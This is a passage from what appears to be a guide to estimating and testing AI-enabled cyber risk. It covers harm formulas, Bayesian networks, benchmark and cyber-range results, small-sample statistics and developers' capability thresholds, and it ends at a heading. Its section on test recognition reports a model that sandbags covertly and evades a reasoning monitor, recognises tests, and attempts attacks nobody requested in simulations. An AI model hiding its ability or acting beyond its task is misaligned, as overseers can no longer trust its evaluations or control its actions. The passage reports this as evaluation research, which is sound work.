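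| Change that the model brings | Chance of success | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | $17 million |
| Choosing a victim rises from 0.9 to 1.0 | 4.8% | $19 million |
| Exploiting the server rises from 0.2 to 0.6 | 13.0% | $52 million |

Tripling the chance of success at any one step triples the overall result, but only an unreliable step can improve that much. Even perfect help with choosing a victim raises the result by only about a tenth, because the group already succeeds at that step nine times in ten. Once the model has raised the exploit step to 0.6, the least reliable step is getting in with a stolen password, at 0.5. A team that tests only exploits on the next model will therefore miss the step where further help could raise the result most.

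The groups would have caused $17 million of the $52 million in expected harm without the model, so the model adds about $35 million. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar formula and subtracts the harm without AI from the harm with it for each attack pathway. A model could also attract new attackers or let each one attack more often. If the number of groups and the attempts per group each rose by half as well, expected harm would reach about $117 million without any further improvement in the model's hacking ability.

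To account for safeguards, a team estimates the share of attackers who can still get the model's full help. Murray and colleagues left this factor out because people could still get around the safeguards on leading models, but they explain how to add it. A team should apply it only to the harm that the model adds. If safeguards left a quarter of the groups with full access, expected harm would be the $17 million expected without the model plus a quarter of the $35 million it adds, or about $26 million. Multiplying the whole $52 million by a quarter would give $13 million, which wrongly assumes that safeguards also stop attacks that don't need the model.

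### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying the step probabilities gives the right answer only if each one is the chance of completing that step after completing all the earlier ones. Estimating each step in isolation can produce a large error. Suppose half of companies have good defences and half have poor ones. At each of two steps, attackers succeed 90% of the time against poor defences and 10% against good ones, so each step averages 50%. Multiplying the averages gives 25%, but the true figure is 41%, because most attackers who complete the first step are attacking a poorly defended company and will probably complete the second.

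Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking experts for the chance that each step succeeds, given that the previous one did. But they still treat every step as either a success or a failure, so their models don't account for an intruder who gets in but leaves traces that make a later alarm more likely.

Attackers can also change route. If a company's new defence cuts the exploit step's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.05, expected harm falls by three quarters, provided the group has no other route. If the group can reach the same server another way with a chance of 0.15, expected harm falls by only a quarter. Before the new defence, an attacker with time to try both routes would have a 32% chance that at least one works, assuming the two chances are independent. Murray and colleagues allow alternative techniques within a step, but not several complete paths to the same harm.

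In *MATRA* (2026), a method for rating risks to systems built from AI agents, the reviewer instead rates each objective an attacker must achieve by its easiest available route, and the whole scenario by its hardest objective. The reviewer also considers all the routes together, in case many moderate ones add up to a serious risk. The method uses levels such as low and high instead of probabilities, so it needs much less data. However, it gives a scenario with one difficult step the same likelihood as a scenario with five equally difficult steps, although an attacker would succeed far less often in the second.

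Defenders adapt too. Murray and colleagues modelled attackers' use of AI in detail but left out new defences because they judged that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders. In the example, if companies responded by protecting their backups and the probability of the last step fell from 0.8 to 0.5, expected harm would drop from $52 million to $32 million. Attackers would then adjust. The ransomware group Cl0p used to encrypt victims' files as well as steal their data, but now increasingly only steals the data, and better backups would do little against that.

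### Nine cyber risks in numbers

The December 2025 study is the fullest attempt so far to put real estimates into the formula. Murray, of the AI risk management group SaferAI, and colleagues built nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur who redirects invoice payments by phishing to a top-level state team that steals secrets. The others cover thieves using bought passwords, sellers of stolen access, denial-of-service attacks, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure. The team kept only scenarios that were realistic, historically common, distinct from one another and likely to involve some benefit from AI. Because of the last condition, the results cannot show how often AI helps attackers in general.

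For each scenario, the team first estimated harm without useful AI, drawing on threat reports, past cases and a specialist's review. It then used two sets of tasks to link a model's test scores to attackers' success. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real flaws from bug bounty programmes.

Nine of the 43 security experts the team approached worked on one scenario, ransomware against small companies. They imagined a model that could solve every task up to a given difficulty and estimated what attackers could do with it. For each factor they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasoning in a workshop and answered again. With ten factors and five tasks from each benchmark, this came to 50 sets of estimates per expert. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew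 values thousands of times, each time from one expert's ranges, to produce a range for the total harm.

The process was too slow for the other eight scenarios, so Murray and colleagues used simulated experts. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the role of five different security specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. They could compare simulated and human experts on the ransomware scenario. There, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never off by more than 15%, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply together, and at some points the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

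The human experts were not a reliable standard either. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task on a benchmark. Some widened their ranges when their guesses were far from the group's average, as a careful estimator might, but others hardly did. The simulated experts were more cautious about quantities, but nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

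The AI available in October 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. A model able to solve every benchmark task would raise it much further. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more. The team estimated each factor's share of the increase by comparing the logarithms of the changes, since logarithms turn multiplication into addition. In the invented example with 50% more groups, 50% more attempts per group and triple the chance of success, the first two factors each account for 21% of the growth and success accounts for 58%. No factor dominated across the nine scenarios, although attempts per attacker was never the largest. A review that measured only success rates would therefore miss much of the estimated increase.

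Expected harm fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI of the time would slow these attackers down or mislead them. But part of the fall comes from how they expressed uncertainty. The baseline estimates included a small chance of very high values, which raised the average. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more even ranges, so the average dropped even where they expected little change. The state espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed a month earlier is also evidence against the result, because Claude did most of the tactical work even though it invented findings.

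Uncertainty grew with the model's ability in almost every scenario. All four factors contributed to it about equally, so better data on any one of them would still leave the total uncertain. In the human estimates for ransomware, the average was higher than the middle half of the results, so a few extreme outcomes accounted for much of the expected harm. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as which risk to address first.

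### A network for phishing

The nine-risk study arranged its factors in a simple Bayesian network, mainly to calculate one total. A fuller network lets reviewers ask more questions. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, January 2026) proposes such networks for AI cyber risk and shows how to build one, using phishing as the example.

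A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts. Each fact is a node with a set of possible states and a probability for each state. An arrow from one node to another means that the state of the first changes the probabilities of the second. In the phishing example, one node is how well the AI writes and another is how well the company's email filter works. Both have arrows to a third node, which is whether an employee opens a malicious message. The team can fill in the probabilities from test results, threat reports, studies of employees or expert judgement. When new evidence arrives for one node, the software updates the probabilities of the others.

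Jackson and colleagues present their diagram as an illustration and do not calculate a risk from it. The following example is meant only to show how such a calculation works. Two of its numbers come from an experiment they cite, in which 54% of people clicked on messages from a fully automated AI system and 12% clicked on ordinary phishing messages. The rest are invented. Suppose AI systems write 30% of phishing emails, and the company's filter stops 70% of those and 90% of the ordinary ones. About 5.7% of all the phishing emails sent would then lead to a click.

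Reviewers can also use the network to reason backwards from a harm to its likely causes. If an employee has clicked, the probability that AI wrote the message is about 85%, even though AI wrote only 30% of the emails. Reviewers can also change one node and see how the results change. If AI wrote 60% of the emails, the click rate would rise to about 10%. If the company then improved its filter to stop 95% of AI-written messages, the rate would fall to about 2%. In this example, the better filter would more than offset the increase in AI-written messages, which a model of attackers alone could not have shown.

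Good probabilities are hard to find. Jackson and colleagues report that the number of phishing attacks recorded in the second quarter of the year roughly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, but the count does not measure how much of the growth AI caused. Security companies, whose reports are a main source of data, may exaggerate threats to sell products. No standard method converts a model's test score into a probability for a node. Someone also has to keep revising the diagram as attackers change their methods. Jackson and colleagues expect early networks to be small and limited to narrow questions, which also suits a single release review.

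### Whether the numbers help a decision

Murray et al. and Jackson et al. think that even uncertain numerical estimates improve decisions. Two reviewers who both call a risk "moderate" may have very different risks in mind. But if one puts the chance of a working exploit at 0.2 and the other at 0.6, they can see where they disagree and design a test to settle it. Developers can also use numbers to estimate how much a safeguard reduces the harm, which they can't do with a list of dangerous abilities. Jackson et al. add that a network built from ranges avoids the false precision of a single score.

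That last claim is too strong. A range covers only the doubts that the experts thought to express. If they all overestimate attackers, or the model leaves out defenders, even a wide range will be in the wrong place. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data link benchmark scores to attackers' success, so their intervals reflect the spread of expert opinion more than measured error. A manager who sees "$52 million" on a slide may overlook these limits.

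A developer that releases a model has judged the likely harm acceptable. That judgement relies on guesses about how many attackers there are and how often they would succeed, even if nobody writes them down. Written estimates are easier to correct, which is a good reason to record them, but not to trust them more than the evidence allows.

These estimates are more reliable for comparisons than for totals. The claim that the model triples the harm depends only on the exploit step, provided the other factors stay the same, so it holds whether there are 30 criminal groups or 300. The figure of $52 million depends on every factor, including the number of groups, which is hard to know. A yearly average also does not show how the harm is distributed. About $17 million a year could mean nine attacks at $2 million each, or a 1% chance of one attack that costs $1.7 billion. Only the second could cross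 a threshold of $1 billion in damage from a single incident, so a team that uses such a threshold has to estimate the chance of a very large loss separately.

The team should then check whether its uncertainty could change the decision. Suppose the developer would restrict access to any model that adds more than $10 million of expected harm a year, and the team believes the model raises the probability of success at the exploit step to between 0.4 and 0.8. With 100 criminal groups, the model adds between $17 million and $52 million, so the developer should restrict access, and a more precise exploit test would not change that decision. If there might be only 30 groups, the added harm could be as low as $5 million, which is below the threshold, so the team would do better to find out how many groups there are.

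## Testing what the model can do

After writing its harm scenarios, a team knows which steps to test but still has to choose how to test them. Developers mainly use four kinds of test, each suited to a different question.

| Test | Question it suits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with automatic marking) | Does the model have this narrow skill, and more of it than the last model? | Whether the model can combine its skills into an attack |
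| Simulated network | Can the model carry out a long attack by itself? | Whether it would succeed against defenders who notice and respond |
| Expert-led assessment | Can the model break real, well-protected software? | How often it would succeed |
| Human trial | How much better do people of a given skill do with the model than without it? | Whether a newer model would help them more |

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among large developers, explains that a developer can clear a new model by using benchmarks to show that it is less capable than an older one already judged safe. If the new model is not less capable, testers check whether it removes a bottleneck in an attack, and if it does, they may simulate a larger part of the attack. OpenAI could not clear GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, by comparing it with an older model, because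 it was the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

### A perfect benchmark score

ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. It contains 41 past flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description, the fix and debugging tools, but no example of an attack. The marking software checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes. The model has five attempts at each flaw and earns full marks if any attempt reaches the last stage.

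*ExploitBench* (2026) appeared in May, and by September Astra had scored 100% on it, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI warned that contamination may have inflated the score, since Astra may have learned about these old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw in V8, and used that one instead. This took skill, but the task was meant to measure a different skill. ExploitGym, a benchmark with 869 tasks, uses an AI judge to prevent such substitutions by confirming that the model used the intended flaw.

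OpenAI responded by building a second set from flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the set contains 20 high-severity flaws in V8, and that Astra ran code of its choosing far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra*, an article by the consultancy noze, gives scores of 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for Sol, compared with 100% and 78.5% on the original benchmark.

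Contamination may not explain the whole drop. The newer flaws could be harder, and OpenAI may have graded the two sets differently. The newer set is still more useful for comparing the models, because the 100% ceiling on the old set hid much of Astra's lead. On the newer set, Astra's score was more than three times Sol's. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test, which it could not have remembered from training.

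### A simulated network

Benchmarks like these test one skill at a time. To test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts without any passwords and has to complete 32 steps to take over the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the test in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system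 that no model had completed before.

Counting completed steps lets testers compare models that never finish, but it doesn't explain why a model stopped. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office systems of Cooling Tower, so AISI did not take the failure as evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that a model may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for one step or because it cannot sustain a long plan.

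The Last Ones test has no active defenders and does not penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

AISI has since spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker. It published the first results on 1 December 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in all 12 attempts, although AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra solved the network in every run it completed, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol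 failed every time.

Zero Energy was easier than a real network in some ways. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected services more directly than AISI intended, and AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons. The network ran automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

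That gap matters because evading detection may be a relative weakness. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, gave Astra and Sol short tasks in three areas. Astra succeeded in every attempt at network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but in only 52% of its attempts at evading detection. Sol succeeded in 51% of its attempts at evading detection.

### Experts and real software

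OpenAI's own security experts also tested Astra on real products, including a widely used browser and an operating system. Astra received the source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (helper agents that it could direct). Its task was to find unknown flaws and use them to break in. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the work, because a hint would have made it unclear whether the test had measured Astra's skill or theirs.

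Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that their copy lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control in less than 12 hours.

These successes are strong evidence of the model's ability, because the products were real and the flaws were new. But OpenAI did not publish how many attempts or targets ended in failure, so they are weak evidence of how often the model succeeds. The mistake with the browser also shows why someone who knows the product well should check the test setup before the team relies on a success.

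Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers a larger set of real software and hardware, and reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, and Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Because Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, a team should not rely much on these labels. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top category, Elite.

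Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while OpenAI reported attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. These findings may be compatible, because the testers used different targets and setups. In one of Irregular's tests, Astra broke into a browser's JavaScript engine, but the testers had turned off a protective layer that an attacker would normally also have to escape. A reviewer who reads that a target was "hardened" should ask which protections were on. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the highest level on its cyber capability scale, based on its own expert-led work and the benchmarks.

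### People with and without the model

To measure how much a model helps a person, which none of these tests does, researchers give people the same tasks with and without it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants, who ranged from novices to people with technical skills, attempted three complete attack chains. Half could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI.

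On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were generally not statistically significant, so they could plausibly be due to chance.

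That does not show that the models gave no help. Suppose 20% of novices finish without AI and 38% with it, which are invented shares chosen to match the trial's 18-point gain. A trial would need almost 100 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, which is more people than RAND had at all skill levels combined. Reviewers should therefore treat the trial as inconclusive about moderate effects.

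Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave novices basic skills, motivation or both, which kept them going. So a developer worried about new attackers should test whether its model helps novices get started, as well as whether it can do the hardest step.

Two features of the trial's design limit what reviewers can conclude from it about a new release. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, so the results reflect the models' safeguards as well as their abilities. The control group had no AI, so the trial did not measure uplift over the older and open-weight models that attackers can already use.

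Trials also take so long that the models tested are old by the time the results appear. When RAND published its results in May 2026, Mythos Preview had already finished AISI's 32-step attack by itself. A randomised biology trial with 153 novices, published in February 2026, used models from mid-2025, so it cannot establish how much a current model would help a beginner in a laboratory.

Biology trials can also make the task too easy. The Frontier Model Forum notes that organisers may give participants a laboratory, the materials and a clear goal, all of which an attacker would have to find alone. Because these trials are expensive, the Forum suggests running them periodically to learn about the general level of risk, rather than before every release. The results can help developers decide what score on a cheaper test should cause concern.

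### Reading small samples

Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which suggests a success rate of 30%, but the true rate could be very different. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, a model would succeed three or more times in only about 1 of every 40 sets of ten attempts. If it were 65%, three or fewer successes would be about equally rare.

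The table gives the range for several results. Where every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, it gives a single limit with 95% confidence.

| Result | True rates compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 (Mythos Preview, April) | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 (newer version, May) | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy) | 78% or more |
| 0 of 7 (Astra on Irregular's Elite challenges) | 35% or less |
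| 0 of 60 (invented) | 5% or less |

The rise from 3 to 6 successes is therefore weak evidence that the newer Mythos Preview was better. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of at least three would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. Smaller gaps are even weaker evidence. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* later reported 3 of 10, but that difference is too small to indicate a trend.

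Failures need the same care, because a model that fails 60 times in a row could still have a true success rate of about 5%, which is enough for a persistent attacker to get in. At that rate, the model has a 95% chance of failing each attempt, so its chance of failing all 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%.

If every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of the upper limit on the success rate. If a release is acceptable only when the success rate is below 1%, the team needs about 300 attempts with no successes. It should do this calculation before testing, using the number of attempts that its attacker profile allows.

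The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the team counts all of them. If a broken tool spoils every run, 300 failures provide no more evidence than one. Leaving out unfinished runs can also distort the success rate. To assess the claim that GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, readers need to know how many runs it did not complete and why.

### Why the real ability may be higher

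Even a very large sample measures only what the model did with the prompts, tools and budget it had. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound because better prompts, further training, longer runs or different tools might reveal more capability.

The budget can matter a great deal. AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt at the 32-step attack (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write). Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. A full run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so the small criminal group profiled earlier, which has at least $50,000, could pay for nearly 600 runs.

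Models can also solve more tasks when given extra attempts. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. According to noze, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts.

Refusals can make a model look less able than it is. Astra scored 63% on a biology test of practical laboratory knowledge. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%, above the 80% it uses as an expert baseline. The true figure probably lies in between. Frontier Model Forum describes the more direct solution of keeping a version of the model that refuses less for testing. Such a version does not always score higher. On one protein test, it scored 0.35 and the ordinary Astra scored 0.40, so OpenAI reported the higher result.

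New tools can make an old test result obsolete. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes private hacking tasks on which leading models scored near zero until mid-2025. By late autumn, they solved about 60% of the hardest group. Irregular credits better reasoning and training data, as well as better scaffolding, the software that runs a model as an agent. Outsiders can build such software around a model after its release, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers leave a margin for improvement or give each result an expiry date.

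Testers need to try only the methods that the attacker in the profile would realistically have the resources and skill to use. If that attacker is a novice, testers can try common ways around refusals and leave out a custom system of 64 agents. They should include such a system when the attacker is a state team, because a low score would be meaningless without it.

A test can understate a model's ability and still overstate the harm it would cause. AISI called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models may well be able to do more than they showed, but they might succeed less often against a real company whose staff respond to alarms. The report should state these two claims separately, because a team needs both to estimate harm.

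### When the model recognises a test

A low score may also mean that the model held back, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI tested whether Astra could do this by telling it to perform badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it failed on purpose, compared with nearly all of those Sol failed on purpose. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

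Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it can hide its ability, not that it did so in other tests. Sandbagging also casts much more doubt on failures than on successes, because a model can deliberately fail to write an exploit but can't fake breaking into a browser when experts check the result. A developer that relies on low scores, as OpenAI did when it kept Astra below the Critical level in biology, therefore needs to take sandbagging more seriously than one that relies on high scores.

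A model would have to recognise tests to hold back only during them, and Astra often recognises them. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% at the second-highest setting. Apollo was testing for deception and sabotage, and said that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere.

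These rates may be too low, because they include only what a model writes down. AISI found that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. A model that can reason that much without writing may notice a test and not mention it.

A model that recognises a test might behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it believes that nothing is real. In AISI's simulations, Astra attempted attacks that nobody had requested, and AISI could not tell which ones Astra would also have attempted outside a simulation.

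Testers can reduce the problem by making tests resemble ordinary work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra produce the next turn. Astra mentioned a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original work and a far higher rate in Apollo's tests. OpenAI also had another model guess which of two records was the original. It picked Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

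### What the report must record

Another team can judge a result only if it knows how the testers produced it. The list below combines the Frontier Model Forum's advice with the problems in the tests above.

| Record | Why another team needs it |
|---|---|
| The question, harm scenario and attacker profile | To check that the test and its budget suit the attacker |
| Exact model version, and whether refusals and filters were on | Astra's results with advanced cyber access do not describe the public version |
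| Tools, prompts, internet access, subagents and any human help | To repeat the test, or to see what the testers did not try |
| Limits on tokens, time, money and attempts, and whether the model was still improving when it reached them | A higher limit might turn a failure into a success |
| Where the tasks came from and when they became public | To judge whether the model could have seen them in training |
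| The marking rule and who checked it | One success in five attempts and five in five may earn the same score |
| Every run, including unfinished and excluded ones | To calculate the rate and its uncertainty |
| The comparison used (an older model, human experts, or people with existing tools) | To see what the model improved on, and by how much |
| Differences from real conditions, including mistakes found later | The Zero Energy router and the browser without its full protections both changed what a success meant |
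| Signs that the model recognised the test or held back | To decide how much weight a low score can bear |
| The date of the test and when to repeat it | Better tools may make the result obsolete |

The testers should also keep full transcripts and have someone read them. In a protein test that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to pick out the working designs from five candidates without being told how many worked. Transcripts revealed a leak that nobody could have found from the scores. Some earlier versions of the model had inferred the number from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true".

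OpenAI's public report leaves out the names of the products Astra broke into and the details of the attacks, because users may not have installed fixes yet. The people who approve the release and any outside reviewer the developer asks to confirm the result still need the complete record.

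## Deciding whether a capability threshold has been crossed

A capability threshold sets out in advance what a developer must do if a model has a particular ability. For example, the developer might have to protect the weights better if the model can find and exploit zero-days without human help. The developer still has to judge from the test results whether the model has that ability.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold usually takes two steps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes each dangerous ability in words. The company then sets "indicative thresholds", which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have the ability. An internal committee reviews the scores and can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that it needs slower and deeper tests. OpenAI also relies on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence,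 so no score is decisive alone. This is sensible because scores can mislead, but it also makes it easier for a developer to explain away an unwelcome result.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold is the probability and severity at which harm becomes unacceptable. An invented example is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the model contributes to an attack costing $1 billion.

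In comments on NIST's first draft guidance, GovAI's researchers argued that risk thresholds are more principled, since harm is what the developer wants to prevent. Capability thresholds are easier to check, since testers can observe an ability but not the probability of a catastrophe. The researchers thought risk estimates were still too unreliable to base release decisions on directly, so they recommended using risk thresholds mainly to work out where to set capability thresholds.

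In the invented ransomware example from earlier, suppose the developer will accept at most $10 million of added harm a year. With 100 criminal groups making two attempts each, the model reaches that limit when it raises the chance of success at the exploit step from 0.2 to about 0.32. Testers can check whether the model raises it that far. With only 30 groups, the figure would be about 0.59. Because the accuracy of the capability threshold depends on the guess about the number of groups, the developer should keep the calculation on file and repeat it when the guess changes.

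GovAI's researchers also define red lines, which are abilities that no safeguard would make acceptable. None of OpenAI's cyber thresholds is a red line, because the company may continue at every level once its safeguards are good enough.

### The companies' cyber thresholds

The first two rows of the table below come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and the three tiers come from its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. The last four rows use the wording in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which compares the thresholds of the Forum's member companies as of January 2026. The companies may have revised their thresholds since then. Anthropic's wording comes from version 2.2 of its policy, which it has replaced.

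| Threshold | Attacker | Ability required | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not specified | Removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | High-standard security, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
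| OpenAI, Critical | None needed for the zero-day condition; someone who supplies a goal for the other | Finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems with no human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | OpenAI halts development until it has specified safeguards good enough for this level |
| OpenAI, Tier 1 | Not specified | Matches public sources, or gives material help with known methods | For all three tiers, no deployment while the residual risk is unacceptable |
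| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Small organisations | As for High, with "substantial" uplift | As above |
| OpenAI, Tier 3 | As for Critical | As for Critical | As above |
| Google DeepMind | Not specified | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Extra safeguards; no details in the wording |
| Anthropic | Not specified | Significantly improves or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | Extra safeguards; no details in the wording |
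| Amazon | A person with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking | Gives material uplift over public tools in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation | Extra safeguards; no details in the wording |
| Meta (two of three) | Not specified | Automatically takes over a well-protected corporate network, or exploits critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can fix them | Extra safeguards; no details in the wording |

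The Forum sees consensus around two abilities: helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and attacking from start to finish without human help. Its own comparison shows looser agreement, since most of the frameworks' wordings mention no attacker. The Forum concedes that the frameworks generally do not address how highly skilled, well-resourced groups would use a model. Microsoft's policy is an exception, because its Critical level covers both a low-skilled attacker who finds major flaws and an expert team that develops novel strategies.

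OpenAI's two documents also set almost the same ability threshold for very different amounts of harm. The governance framework's Tier 3 repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical wording almost exactly, but the Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe only if thousands of people are killed or gravely injured or the damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, while the governance framework starts at 50 deaths or $1 billion. A developer worried about a $1 billion attack should normally set a lower ability threshold than one worried about a $200 billion attack.

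### Thresholds built on novelty

Anthropic and OpenAI both separate known biological and chemical weapons from novel ones. At OpenAI, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. It reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention.

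A novelty threshold rests on the reasoning that help with known weapons makes attacks more frequent, while a new pathogen could cause a kind of disaster for which society has few defences. Novelty is hard to test in biology, because nobody can responsibly build a new pathogen to find out whether a model's design works. In software, the maintainers of a product can confirm within days that a flaw is new and that an exploit works. A novelty threshold in biology therefore has to rely on less direct evidence and needs a wider safety margin.

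### The "cannot rule out" rule

Test results often don't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI notes in its governance framework that some tests can show a model is below a threshold, but a high score on them does not prove it has crossed. In unclear cases, the company has taken the cautious approach of treating a model as over the threshold unless the evidence shows it is below.

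Suppose the threshold is a 10% success rate at a certain attack. The table shows how the classification changes with the rule, using results and 95% limits from the discussion of small samples.

| Result | True rates compatible with it | If the developer requires proof that the model is over | If it requires proof that the model is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 60 | 5% or less | Below | Below |
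| 0 of 7 | 35% or less | Below | Over |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | Below | Over |
| 12 of 12 | 78% or more | Over | Over |

A model that failed all seven attempts counts as having crossed the threshold, because seven attempts are too few to rule out a 10% success rate. This rule makes a developer test more if it wants the lighter duties, although it may look unfair to the developer. If crossing the threshold required proof of danger, a developer could keep its model below the threshold by testing less.

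The rule also has drawbacks. Defenders may lose access to a useful model that never crossed the threshold, and a developer that has already accepted the label may skip the expensive tests that would show how far the model exceeds it. The rule's effect also depends on how much evidence is needed to rule out a crossing. If one low benchmark score is enough, the rule changes nothing. Where a model may be performing below its real ability, the Preparedness Framework suggests testing in a way that overcomes this or using a cautious upper estimate of that ability.

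OpenAI's governance framework gives the rule only as an example of how the company has applied safety margins in the past. A developer could easily make the rule a standing commitment and state how much evidence it requires.

### How OpenAI classified Astra

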